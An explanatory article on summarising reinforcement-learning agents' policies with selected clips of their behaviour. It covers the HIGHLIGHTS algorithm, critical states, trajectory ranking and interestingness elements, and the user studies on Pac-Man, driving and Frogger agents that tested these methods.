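# Summarising a reinforcement-learning agent's policy with selected examples of its behaviour, and what the examples reveal about its reward function

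## What a policy summary is and what it is used for

A policy summary is a small set of short examples of an agent's behaviour, from which a person can learn how the agent acts without watching it for hours. Most summaries consist of video clips, but some are text. The agent is a computer program trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its choices to increase the total. Researchers have trained programs in this way to play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots. What the program learns is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which nobody can read as a set of instructions. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the program must therefore judge it largely by its behaviour, but it could meet far too many situations for a person to check each one.

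### Reinforcement learning in a game of Ms. Pac-Man

Much of the research uses the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which is also simple enough to use for explaining the vocabulary. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a version in which a small pellet is worth 10 points and a large "power pellet" 50. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for a limited time, and each is worth 200 points.

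A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and the pellets that remain. An *action* is a single move up, down, left or right. The *reward function* gives the agent a number for each state and action, here the points that the move earns. The next state depends partly on chance, because the ghosts chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise wander. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies assign probabilities to several actions instead of selecting one. A *trajectory* is a stretch of play recorded as consecutive states and the actions taken in them.

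Training makes the agent maximise its total reward over time, which can mean passing up a pellet now for a ghost later. Most methods count later rewards for somewhat less: they multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay. The *Q-value* of an action a in a state s is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent expects if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards:

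Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the move itself, r₂ is the reward for the next move, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and Pac-Man is at a junction. To the left is only one small pellet. To the right is a power pellet, and four moves after eating it Pac-Man will catch a ghost. The Q-value of going left is 10, and the Q-value of going right is 50 + 0.9⁴ × 200, or about 181, so an agent that follows its Q-values goes right. At another junction the two Q-values might be 181 and 180, and the choice would hardly matter. Several methods select clips based on how much the choice of move matters.

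The Q-values an agent learns are only estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the best action now available, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. After little training the estimates can be poor, which makes any summary that relies on them less reliable.

Two further methods start from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal under that function. Imitation learning predicts an agent's actions from its actions in similar states, without inferring a reward function.

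### The summarisation problem

Amir and Amir formally define the problem as choosing, from records of an agent acting, a set of trajectories T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩. Each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them, ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩. The number k is a small budget that represents the time and mental effort a viewer can spare. In their experiments k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 states from 50 simulated games. They chose trajectories over single states because one state and one action mean little without context. For example, one second of film of a self-driving car would tell a passenger almost nothing.

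*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) also allows a version of the problem that doesn't fix k and instead seeks the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space. Neither version specifies what makes one set of clips better than another. When k is 5, any five trajectories satisfy the definition, so the difficulty lies in deciding how to choose among them.

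People can instead watch the agent act. Showing them whole episodes works poorly because much of each episode is uneventful, and a bored viewer may stop watching or miss the few important moments. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour.

Watching only the first few minutes of an agent's play can mislead viewers about its skill, although it saves time. Amir and Amir tested this with three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, whose average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people watched clips of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Clips from the start of play were particularly misleading for the pair furthest apart in skill, which should have been the easiest to judge. From the viewers' comments,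 the researchers guessed that the best agent took more risks early on and that viewers saw its risky turns as a sign that it would soon be caught.

A performance figure does not show people which situations an agent handles badly. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without an accident, but still does not know which situations the car cannot handle.

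### Explaining one decision and summarising a whole policy

Most methods for explaining a trained agent do not use selected examples of its behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what each method explains: a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the policy as a whole. Explanations of a single action are called "local", and explanations of the policy are called "global". Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the reasons the program prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, normally after it has done so. A summary shows what treatment the program would give to each of a range of patients, before anyone relies on the program.

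Policy summaries are also a minority among the global methods. Saulières counted 88 works that make the policy readable, for example by learning a decision tree that approximates it, and 29 that summarise it, of which 13 use sequences of states and actions. A decision tree gives the viewer a rule, though it may only approximate the agent's own, whereas with clips the viewer sees what the agent did and has to work out the rule. Clips are therefore easy to watch, but their usefulness depends on how people generalise from five examples to thousands of unseen situations.

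### Three parts of the work

*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) divided the task of making a summary into three parts, and later surveys describe the field in the same terms.

One part of summarising a policy is representing the states. An agent may base its decisions on data that no viewer could follow. Amir and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue robot that works with raw readings from several sensors, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. Somebody has to translate the readings into the operator's terms, perhaps with help from domain experts. The translation also leaves fewer distinct states to select from.

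The formal problem covers the selection of states. Amir and colleagues list several possible criteria: how much the choice of action matters in a state, how well the chosen states cover the range of situations, how often the agent will encounter them, and whether rival agents would act differently in them. These criteria can conflict. A selection based only on how much the choice of action matters might repeatedly show the robot escaping from collapsing buildings but never show it searching in smoke.

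The remaining part is the interface. Video is the natural medium for showing the behaviour of a robot or a car. A program that gives investment advice can't be filmed, so its summary might consist of plots of market trends labelled with the chosen action. Text can also describe agents that are easy to film. In the experiment in *From Actions to Words* (2025), people compared written summaries with video clips of agents in a small grid world. Amir and colleagues also propose letting viewers ask to see more, for example by describing a rescue scenario and seeing what the robot would do in it.

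### Uses, and what each requires of the selection

The formal problem does not include a criterion for selecting examples, so the criterion has to come from the viewer's purpose. Someone choosing between two agents needs to see situations in which the agents would act differently. A clip of a situation in which both would do the same thing takes up limited space in the summary without helping the viewer choose.

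A person who supervises an agent has to know when to step in. Some states are critical in the supervisor's view because the choice of action matters greatly, as when the car in front brakes hard. Huang and colleagues argue that the supervisor need not interfere in such a state after watching the agent act correctly in similar ones, but should take over at once if the state has no counterpart among those the policy treats as critical. The supervisor has to infer this from what is missing from the summary, so the argument holds only if the summary includes every kind of state that the policy treats as critical. A summary limited to five clips may leave some kinds out simply for lack of room.

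Huang and colleagues tested this reasoning on 72 participants using the game Pong, in which a paddle must meet a moving ball, and found that people did not follow it very closely. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in the critical states still chose to take control in similar ones. Seeing a clip in which the paddle made the wrong move sharply lowered people's trust. Leaving one kind of critical state out of the summary did not significantly lower their stated trust, although they tended to intervene somewhat more. The researchers suspect that people give a policy the benefit of the doubt in so simple a game. Even so, the result suggests that a summary meant to help viewers find a fault should show that fault. Amir and Amir similarly argue that a summary of an agent should include its failures, unlike the highlight films that sports scouts use, which often show only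 a player's successes.

After finding a fault, developers often still need to know which goal the agent's action served. In the experiment in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), viewers often mistook one goal for another, even when watching video.

One use of a policy summary is to help people predict what an agent will do in a new situation. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a passenger whose self-driving car brakes suddenly in order to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well above speed will expect this, but one who does not may be frightened. The best clips for this use are those that let the viewer reconstruct the policy, so the choice of clips depends on how the viewer generalises. One person might use something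 like imitation learning, assuming that the car will repeat what it did in similar traffic. Another might work out what the car is optimising and predict from that. Amir and colleagues report that the reconstructed policy is often inaccurate when examples selected for one kind of learner are shown to the other. Nobody knew in 2019 which kind of learner a given person resembles.

The last use is learning the agent's objective, meaning its reward function or at least the trade-offs in it. Huang, Held and colleagues want viewers to get a rough sense of how a car weighs speed against distance from other cars, and don't expect them to write down an equation. Viewers can learn about this trade-off from a clip of the car merging into a lane with another car in it, because a cautious car drops back and an aggressive one cuts in. They can't learn about it from a clip of an empty highway, where the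 car keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it weighs the two.

### Why clips of skill can be poor evidence of aims

Suppose a clip shows Pac-Man eating a power pellet, turning round and catching a ghost. The clip clearly shows that the agent can do this, but it is weak evidence of what the agent is rewarded for. An agent rewarded only for catching ghosts would behave the same way, and so might one rewarded for every kind of point. To tell them apart, a viewer would need to see the agent choose between chasing a ghost and eating pellets.

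An experiment by Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, shows how difficult it can be to infer an agent's reward priorities from clips of its behaviour. They trained Pac-Man agents with different weights on the sources of reward and made clips with a version of HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's algorithm for finding the moments where the choice of action matters most. Such clips had helped people pick the better player in earlier experiments. Here, viewers had to say, for each pair of reward sources, which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. One agent had a weight of 10 on eating ghosts and 0.1 on eating pellets. Only 30% of the people who watched its HIGHLIGHTS clips correctly said that it ranked ghosts above ordinary pellets, about what guessing among three answers would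 give. Among those who watched randomly chosen clips of the same agent, 12% answered correctly.

This case was hard because the maze holds so many pellets that the agent's Q-values for pellets and ghosts were close together. Across all three Pac-Man agents, HIGHLIGHTS clips helped viewers more than random clips did, but they made no significant difference in a second environment, a simulated highway. Bar charts that split the Q-values by source of reward helped viewers more in both environments.

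Because pellets were so abundant, an agent with equal weights on every reward source spent its effort mainly on ordinary pellets, even though a single ghost brought it at least twenty times the reward of a pellet. Septon and colleagues therefore could not infer the agents' priorities from the reward functions alone, and had to determine the correct answers by studying each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. A viewer could accurately report what the equally weighted agent spends its time on and still be wrong about which event earns it the most reward.

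## Selecting the moments where the choice of action matters most

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that made the clips in Septon and colleagues' experiment, selects states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot of future reward. Amir and Amir call this potential loss the importance of the state, and calculate it from the agent's Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum range over all the actions available in s. A driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time, so the importance of that state is low. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the importance is high. Researchers had already used this measure to decide when one agent should advise another that is still learning.

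### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The algorithm runs while the agent plays. It keeps a record of the last l states and actions, and a list of up to k clips ranked by importance. After each move it goes through these steps:

1. It adds the new state and action to the record, deleting the oldest entry if the record is full.
2. It calculates the importance of the new state.
3. If the list has fewer than k clips, it adds the new state. If the list is full, it adds the new state only if that state is more important than the lowest-ranked clip, which it then deletes.
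4. Ten moves after adding a state, it saves the current record as the clip for that state.
5. It adds no other state until 50 moves have passed.

With l set to 40, a clip shows the important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it.

The 50-move gap prevents a single chase from producing several overlapping clips, but it can also make the algorithm leave out a better moment. Suppose the algorithm adds a near miss with an importance of 60 to its list, and 30 moves later Pac-Man escapes from a corner in a state with an importance of 190. The algorithm skips the escape because it falls within the gap.

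Amir and Amir selected clips during play because this saves time and memory and lets the algorithm run while the agent trains, without extra overhead. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, instead recorded 10,000 steps of play and selected clips afterwards, starting from the highest-ranked state. This avoids leaving out an important moment because a less important one came first.

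### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and repeated clips

If the most important states in a game resemble each other, HIGHLIGHTS can fill all five places with versions of the same event. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that changes the comparison in step 3. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. This requires a measure of similarity, such as the Euclidean distance between the lists of numbers that describe the two states.

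Suppose a full summary contains an escape from ghosts with importance 190, and its lowest-ranked clip, with importance 60, shows Pac-Man eating a power pellet. The agent then escapes again, with importance 150. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet clip with the new escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the two escapes and leave the summary unchanged because the new one is less important.

This rule is better at keeping a summary varied than at making it varied. If all five places already hold escapes with an importance above 100, a power pellet with an importance of 60 won't be added, however different it looks. Huber and colleagues' version avoids this problem by working down the ranking and skipping any state that is too close to one it has already chosen. To set the cut-off, they measured the distances between 1,000 randomly chosen states and treated the closest 3% as too similar.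 They found no obvious duplicates when they checked a sample by eye.

### Two experiments with Pac-Man

In the first of Amir and Amir's experiments, the 40 people who judged agents from the opening minutes of play also judged them from HIGHLIGHTS clips and from randomly chosen clips. Each person made nine choices, one for each of three pairs of agents with each kind of clip. A second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the opening minutes with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

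Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the odds under one method divided by the odds under another. If people chose correctly half the time with one kind of clip, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly about 70% of the time with the other, and a ratio of 12.09 about 92%.

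| Comparison | Participants | Pairs of agents | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against opening minutes | 40 | All three | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | All three | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 48 | All three | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | All three | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 48 | 200 and 400 games of training | 4.2 |

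The very large ratio in the first row is partly due to how misleading the opening minutes were, so random clips are a fairer comparison. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips significantly for only one pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the agents trained for 200 and 400 games were too alike to tell apart with any clips, while those trained for 200 and 2,000 games were so different that random clips were enough. In the second experiment, and in the combined data from both, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs.

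HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Viewers of the HIGHLIGHTS clips did worse on this pair than those in the first experiment, which could have exaggerated the benefit of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. However, the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir added the HIGHLIGHTS results from the first experiment.

The viewers' explanations suggest that the more varied clips helped in this case by showing specific evidence of both a failure and a skill. Many viewers pointed out that the less trained agent got caught by a ghost in one clip, or that the other agent ate ghosts. With basic HIGHLIGHTS clips of the same two agents, people tended to rely on a general impression or on how many pellets were left on the board.

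Participants also rated which of two summaries of the same agent was more helpful. They significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips only for the agent trained for 2,000 games. This agent could lead ghosts towards a power pellet and then eat them. The HIGHLIGHTS clips showed this skill, but only some of the random clips did. The weaker agents had fewer skills for a summary to show.

### Viewers' confidence did not track their accuracy

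Amir and Amir asked viewers how confident they were in each choice. In the first experiment, when comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, viewers were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but no more confident. For the other two pairs of agents, accuracy did not differ significantly, but viewers were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS clips for one pair and with random clips for the other. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clips improved accuracy over random clips without changing confidence.

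People were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with basic HIGHLIGHTS for both the hardest and the easiest pair. They were also more accurate for the hardest pair, but not for the easiest. Amir and Amir suspect that people who have seen only a short summary think it was sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

Septon and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their bar charts made viewers more accurate than clips alone did, but no more confident or satisfied with the explanation. Asking people only whether they found a summary helpful is therefore a poor test of whether they understood the agent.

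### Agents with more actions

The agents in the 2018 experiments had at most four moves and calculated their Q-values from seven features of the game. Huber and colleagues wanted to summarise neural-network agents that learned from the pixels of the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. These agents have nine actions, some of them redundant. In many positions "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, so an agent may rarely try one of them. The Q-value of that action can be arbitrarily low, and it then determines the importance of the state even though it gives a viewer no useful information.

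Huber and colleagues found that two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. They replaced the lowest Q-value in the formula with the second highest:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The two formulas can select very different moments. Suppose Pac-Man has four moves and loses points when a ghost catches him. State A is an empty stretch of maze. In state B, three moves are safe and the fourth runs into a ghost. In state C, one move leads to several ghosts that Pac-Man can eat, and the others lead to a few pellets.

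| State | Q-values of the four moves | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 40, 38, 37, −160 | 200 | 2 |
| C | 200, 20, 15, 10 | 190 | 180 |

Best minus worst ranks B first, because a blunder there loses 200 points. Best minus second best ranks C first, because C has only one good move, while B's second-best move is almost as good as its best. The second formula therefore scores B barely higher than the empty stretch of maze.

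The better choice depends on what the viewer needs to know. A clip of C shows whether the agent can find the one good move, while a clip of B shows whether it avoids a disastrous one. Someone deciding whether to rely on a self-driving car would surely want to see the latter. But best minus second best would give a score near zero to a moment when the car could avoid a pedestrian equally well by braking or swerving.

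Redundant actions can also distort the newer formula. If an agent gave both "left" and "up-left" a value of 200 in state C, the score would drop from 180 to 0. Septon and colleagues used the same formula for their Pac-Man agents and report that redundant actions always had low Q-values. The formula therefore suits those agents, but it might fail with an agent that had learned the value of every action accurately.

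Huber and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with the new formula on 133 people, about half of whom saw clips with a coloured overlay showing which parts of the screen influenced the agent. Participants had to pick the better player in three pairs of agents, so guessing would give 1.5 correct answers on average. Without the overlay, people shown random clips averaged 1.63 and people shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips averaged 2.1, a significant difference. With the overlay, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips was smaller and not significant.

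Participants also selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. One agent had been rewarded only for eating power pellets, and another had received an extra penalty when ghosts caught it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewers scored higher than viewers of random clips (2.5 versus 1.5 without the overlay) and more often identified the object the agent was after. This is better evidence than Septon and colleagues' that clips can reveal an agent's aims, but the task was easier because viewers could succeed by noticing that an agent went after power pellets, without having to say whether it valued ghosts above ordinary pellets.

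Huber and colleagues did not show viewers clips selected by the older formula, so their experiment does not establish that the new one is better for people. Septon and colleagues used the best-minus-second-best formula for Pac-Man, where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped viewers, and the best-minus-worst formula for the highway, where HIGHLIGHTS did not. They attribute the lack of benefit on the highway to the narrow range of behaviour possible there, but the formula changed along with the environment, so their study can't separate the two effects.

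### Critical states

Huang and colleagues developed a similar method in 2018 to help people decide how far to trust a robot. They call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions there, and give two definitions. One uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions, and counts s as critical if their entropy is below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

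Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the actions. With four equally likely actions, it is about 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17.

This definition works only if the policy acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that almost always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with a method that rewards randomness as well as success. This method favours predictable actions only in states where they lead to more success.

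The other definition compares the best action with the average over all |A| available actions:

max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a) > t

This is the amount the agent would expect to lose by picking an action at random. For the Pac-Man states A, B and C, it is 1.5, 51.25 and 138.75. This measure ranks C first, as best minus second best does, but still scores B far above A. Huang and colleagues found this definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can appear random without behaving differently. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at a maximum, the policy can spread its probability over many commands above the cap that all have the same effect.

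To avoid showing near-identical states, they recorded 10,000 steps of driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters, and showed viewers the most critical state from each. They measured similarity by the output of the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network, so two scenes that look different to a person could fall into the same cluster.

Their main study tested whether these states helped people distinguish two policies for steering a simulated car past slower traffic. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed on average once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640. The crash rates were close, partly because the cars could only steer and often could not avoid a collision. But the less trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other handled.

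Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw the critical states of both policies, another saw a minute of continuous driving by each, and the third saw each policy in randomly selected states. They all then said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of which were critical. The group that had seen critical states said they would be significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The difference was not significant in the other two groups.

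The results for stated trust were weaker. People who had seen critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take control, across both policies. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that critical states build trust. For the worse policy, though, more trust could be a disadvantage, since people would intervene less often in a car with known faults.

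A list of critical states can also show that a policy has learned the wrong distinctions. The worse policy treated some harmless situations as critical. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust such a policy if it performs well in training, but they suspect not, because its mistaken priorities may make it fail in new situations.

### Ranking whole trajectories

HIGHLIGHTS gives a clip the score of a single state and adds the rest for context. Amir and Amir suggested that future versions could score an entire trajectory instead. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, do this by averaging over all the steps in a trajectory τ:

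I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)] × R(s, a)

R in this formula is a weight, not the reward function. Several weights were tested, including one that measures how strongly the policy prefers one action. The most successful was |V(s) / V(s_final)|, where V(s) is the total future reward the agent expects from state s and s_final is the goal state. This weight is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal. If two states both have a Q-value spread of 10 but have weights of 0.2 and 0.9, they contribute 2 and 9 to the sum.

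Clifford F and colleagues applied the method to trajectories collected throughout training, including clumsy early attempts and skilled later ones. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land within 1,000 steps. The five trajectories ranked highest by the new measure averaged a reward of 207 and a length of 319 steps. The five ranked highest by Q-value spread alone averaged a reward of 117, and all ran to the time limit. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm as quickly as possible, the difference was tiny, with averages of 68.8 and 70 steps.

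They also checked whether the agent could have done better than in the trajectory the measure selected. At each step, they made the agent take a different action and then let it continue with its normal policy. Every alternative took longer in Acrobot and earned less reward in LunarLander. When they selected a trajectory by Q-value spread alone, some alternatives did better.

These results show that the measure finds an agent's best performances, which is different from giving a fair picture of its policy. Someone who saw only the five best landings would probably overestimate how often the spacecraft lands safely. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also less useful once training is complete, because most trajectories are then almost equally good. In such cases, they suggest returning to a few critical states within one trajectory. Their experiments involved no human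 viewers, so it remains unknown whether trajectories selected this way help people understand an agent better.

### When the agent misjudges what matters

All these methods depend on the agent's own estimates or policy. Suppose an agent has not yet learned that ghosts are dangerous, and gives the fatal move in state B a value of 36 instead of −160. The importance of the state falls from 200 to 4, and HIGHLIGHTS is unlikely to select it. The viewer then doesn't see how the agent behaves near a ghost, where it most needs watching.

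Amir and Amir suggest this as one possible reason viewers showed no significant preference for HIGHLIGHTS clips of the less trained agents. Those agents also had fewer skills to display, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even with poor estimates, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips still helped people tell apart the two least trained agents.

They propose combining the importance estimates of several agents, so that a state one agent overlooks could still enter its summary. They did not test this, and Huber et al. and Septon et al. continued to use each agent's own Q-values. Combining estimates would also require a common scale, because doubling every reward doubles an agent's Q-values, and therefore the importance of every state, without changing which policy is best. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the inexactness of Q-values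 and the difficulty of comparing them between agents as weaknesses of current summary methods. Amitai and Amir (2022) also argue in *I Don’t Think So* that separate summaries of two agents are of limited use for comparing them.

### The number of actions

Adding an action to a state can never reduce the difference in value between the best and worst actions, and one terrible action can increase it greatly. In a game with dozens of actions, almost every state may include a disastrous move that no trained agent would choose. The measure then mostly reflects how bad the worst action is and reveals little about the decisions the agent faces.

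The number of actions also affects Huang and colleagues' average, but in the opposite direction when only one move is bad. If state B had eight moves worth 40 and one worth −160, best minus worst would still be 200. The gap between the best move and the average would fall from about 51 to 22, because a random choice would rarely be fatal.

Amir and Amir suggested two possible replacements, the variance of the Q-values and regret, which is the loss from choosing an action other than the best one. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 86 for state B and 80 for state C, so by this measure avoiding a disaster and finding a rare opportunity are almost equally important. Amir and Amir did not test either measure in their experiments. Huber and colleagues showed viewers clips chosen by best minus second best, but compared them only with random clips, so there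 is little evidence about which measure gives people the most accurate picture of an agent.

### Rare moments and ordinary ones

Viewers of a HIGHLIGHTS summary can't tell how often its scenes occur. A clip of Pac-Man being caught could show something that happens in every game or only once in 50 games. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes justified their choice of agent by a single event, and warned that viewers could give such events too much or too little weight.

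Random clips reflect frequency better because common states are more likely to appear in them, but they made people worse at choosing between agents. Amir and Amir recommend considering how likely each state is when making a summary, and showing viewers that likelihood. A caption such as "this happened in 3 of 50 games" would be one simple way to show it. Neither their experiments nor those of Huber and colleagues gave viewers this information.

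## Selecting moments that show weaknesses as well as strengths

HIGHLIGHTS ranks every state on one scale, so its clips tend to show one kind of moment. A developer looking for faults may also need to see where the agent's choices vary, and what it does in ordinary situations and when things go badly. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for several kinds of moment, which they call interestingness elements. They tested seven of them on viewers.

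### The seven elements

The elements come from records that an agent can keep while it acts. Most are counts: n(s) is the number of visits to state s, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a there, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to state s′. Dividing n(s, a, s′) by n(s, a) gives P̂(s′|s, a), the estimated probability that the action leads to s′. The method also uses V(s), the value of state s, which is the Q-value of the best action there.

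*Frequent* and *infrequent situations* are the states with the highest and lowest n(s). Frequent ones show the agent's typical behaviour. Infrequent ones are harder to interpret, because a state can be rare for several reasons. An agent in a maze may seldom visit a corner because it is hard to reach and not on the way out, while an agent in a game may have learned to avoid a place where it died early in training.

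*Certain* and *uncertain executions* are states in which the agent nearly always does the same thing, or does many different things. The measure is the evenness of its choices:

ξ(s) = −Σ p(a|s) ln p(a|s) / ln N

Here p(a|s) is n(s, a)/n(s), the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. ξ is the entropy that Huang and colleagues used to find critical states, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. If an agent visits a state with four actions 200 times and takes each action 50 times, ξ is 1. If it takes one action 194 times and the others twice each, the entropy is 0.17 and the maximum is 1.39, so ξ is 0.12. In their experiment, Sequeira and Gervasio counted a state as certain if ξ was 0.1 or below and uncertain if it was 0.85 or above, so a state where the agent chose the same action 194 times out of 200 would narrowly miss being counted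 as certain.

The action counts include actions taken during training as well as afterwards, to catch states that were hard to learn. A state can therefore count as uncertain because the agent tried many actions there early on, even if it has since settled on one. A clip of the trained agent in that state may then show no hesitation.

*Minima* and *maxima* are low and high points in the agent's own estimates of value, V(s). A state is a minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent has reached from it in one move, and a maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for all of them. A state worth 40 that leads only to states worth 45 and 60 is a minimum, even if states elsewhere in the game are worth less. Maxima show what the agent has learned to seek, and minima show how it gets out of difficulty. But for the best agent in the experiment, the minima also included the ordinary positions from which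 it started again after a success.

The last element, the *most likely sequence to a maximum*, is a longer stretch of play that starts in a minimum. The method finds it in three steps:

1. It builds a graph in which the points are states and the links are the moves the agent has made, weighted by their probability.
2. Starting from a minimum, it finds the most likely path to each maximum, using a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the shortest route through a network.
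3. It multiplies the probability of each path by the value of the maximum at its end, and selects the path with the highest result.

The probability of a path is the product of p(a|s) and P̂(s′|s, a) at each step. (The paper prints a sum, but adding up the steps would not give a probability.) A path with a probability of 0.5 that ends in a state worth 100 scores 0.5 × 100 = 50. A path with a probability of 0.3 that ends in a state worth 200 scores 60, so the method selects it even though the agent is less likely to follow it. The selected sequence therefore tends to show the agent's larger successes.

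### Filling the clip budget

Within each element, the method prefers the most extreme examples, such as the most visited state. It also tries to keep the clips varied. When a summary already holds k clips and another candidate arrives, the method considers all k + 1 and keeps the k clips that maximise

max d(sᵢ, sⱼ) × min d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where d is a distance between 0 and 1, and the maximum and minimum range over all pairs of clips in the set. Say a summary has room for three clips and holds ones at positions 0, 0.1 and 0.9 on some scale, and the new candidate is at 0.5. The present set scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Replacing the clip at 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, which is the best score available, so the new clip goes in. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would have made the exchange only if the new state were more important than the one most similar to it.

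The outcome depends on how the designer measures distance. In their experiment, Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score, so that viewers would see early and late stages of play. Two clips of the same blunder at different scores would therefore count as varied.

### The Frogger study

The experiment used the arcade game Frogger. The player moves a frog up, down, left or right. The frog starts at the bottom of the screen and must cross a road full of cars, a strip of grass, and then a river, by jumping on logs, to reach a lilypad. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, the frog falls into the river or rides a log off the screen, or a level takes more than 100 moves. The standard reward function gives 5,000 for reaching a lilypad, −200 for a death, −300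 for losing the last life and −1 for every move.

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents for 2,000 games each, then recorded another 2,000. The "optimised" agent could see cars at a moderate distance, which they had tuned for good play. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from much further away. This made it cautious, so cars hit it less often, but it kept running out of moves. The "fear-water" agent had the same range of vision as the optimised one but received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river.

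| Agent | Mean level reached | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers compared 11 ways of selecting clips. Six used four clips of a single kind: maxima, minima, or certain, uncertain, frequent or infrequent moments. Three used two clips from each end of a scale, for example two frequent and two infrequent moments. One used six clips, one of each kind, and one showed a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum. An ordinary clip had 21 steps and lasted about five seconds. The sequence could have up to 80 steps, nearly as many as four ordinary clips, so it did not necessarily save the viewer time.

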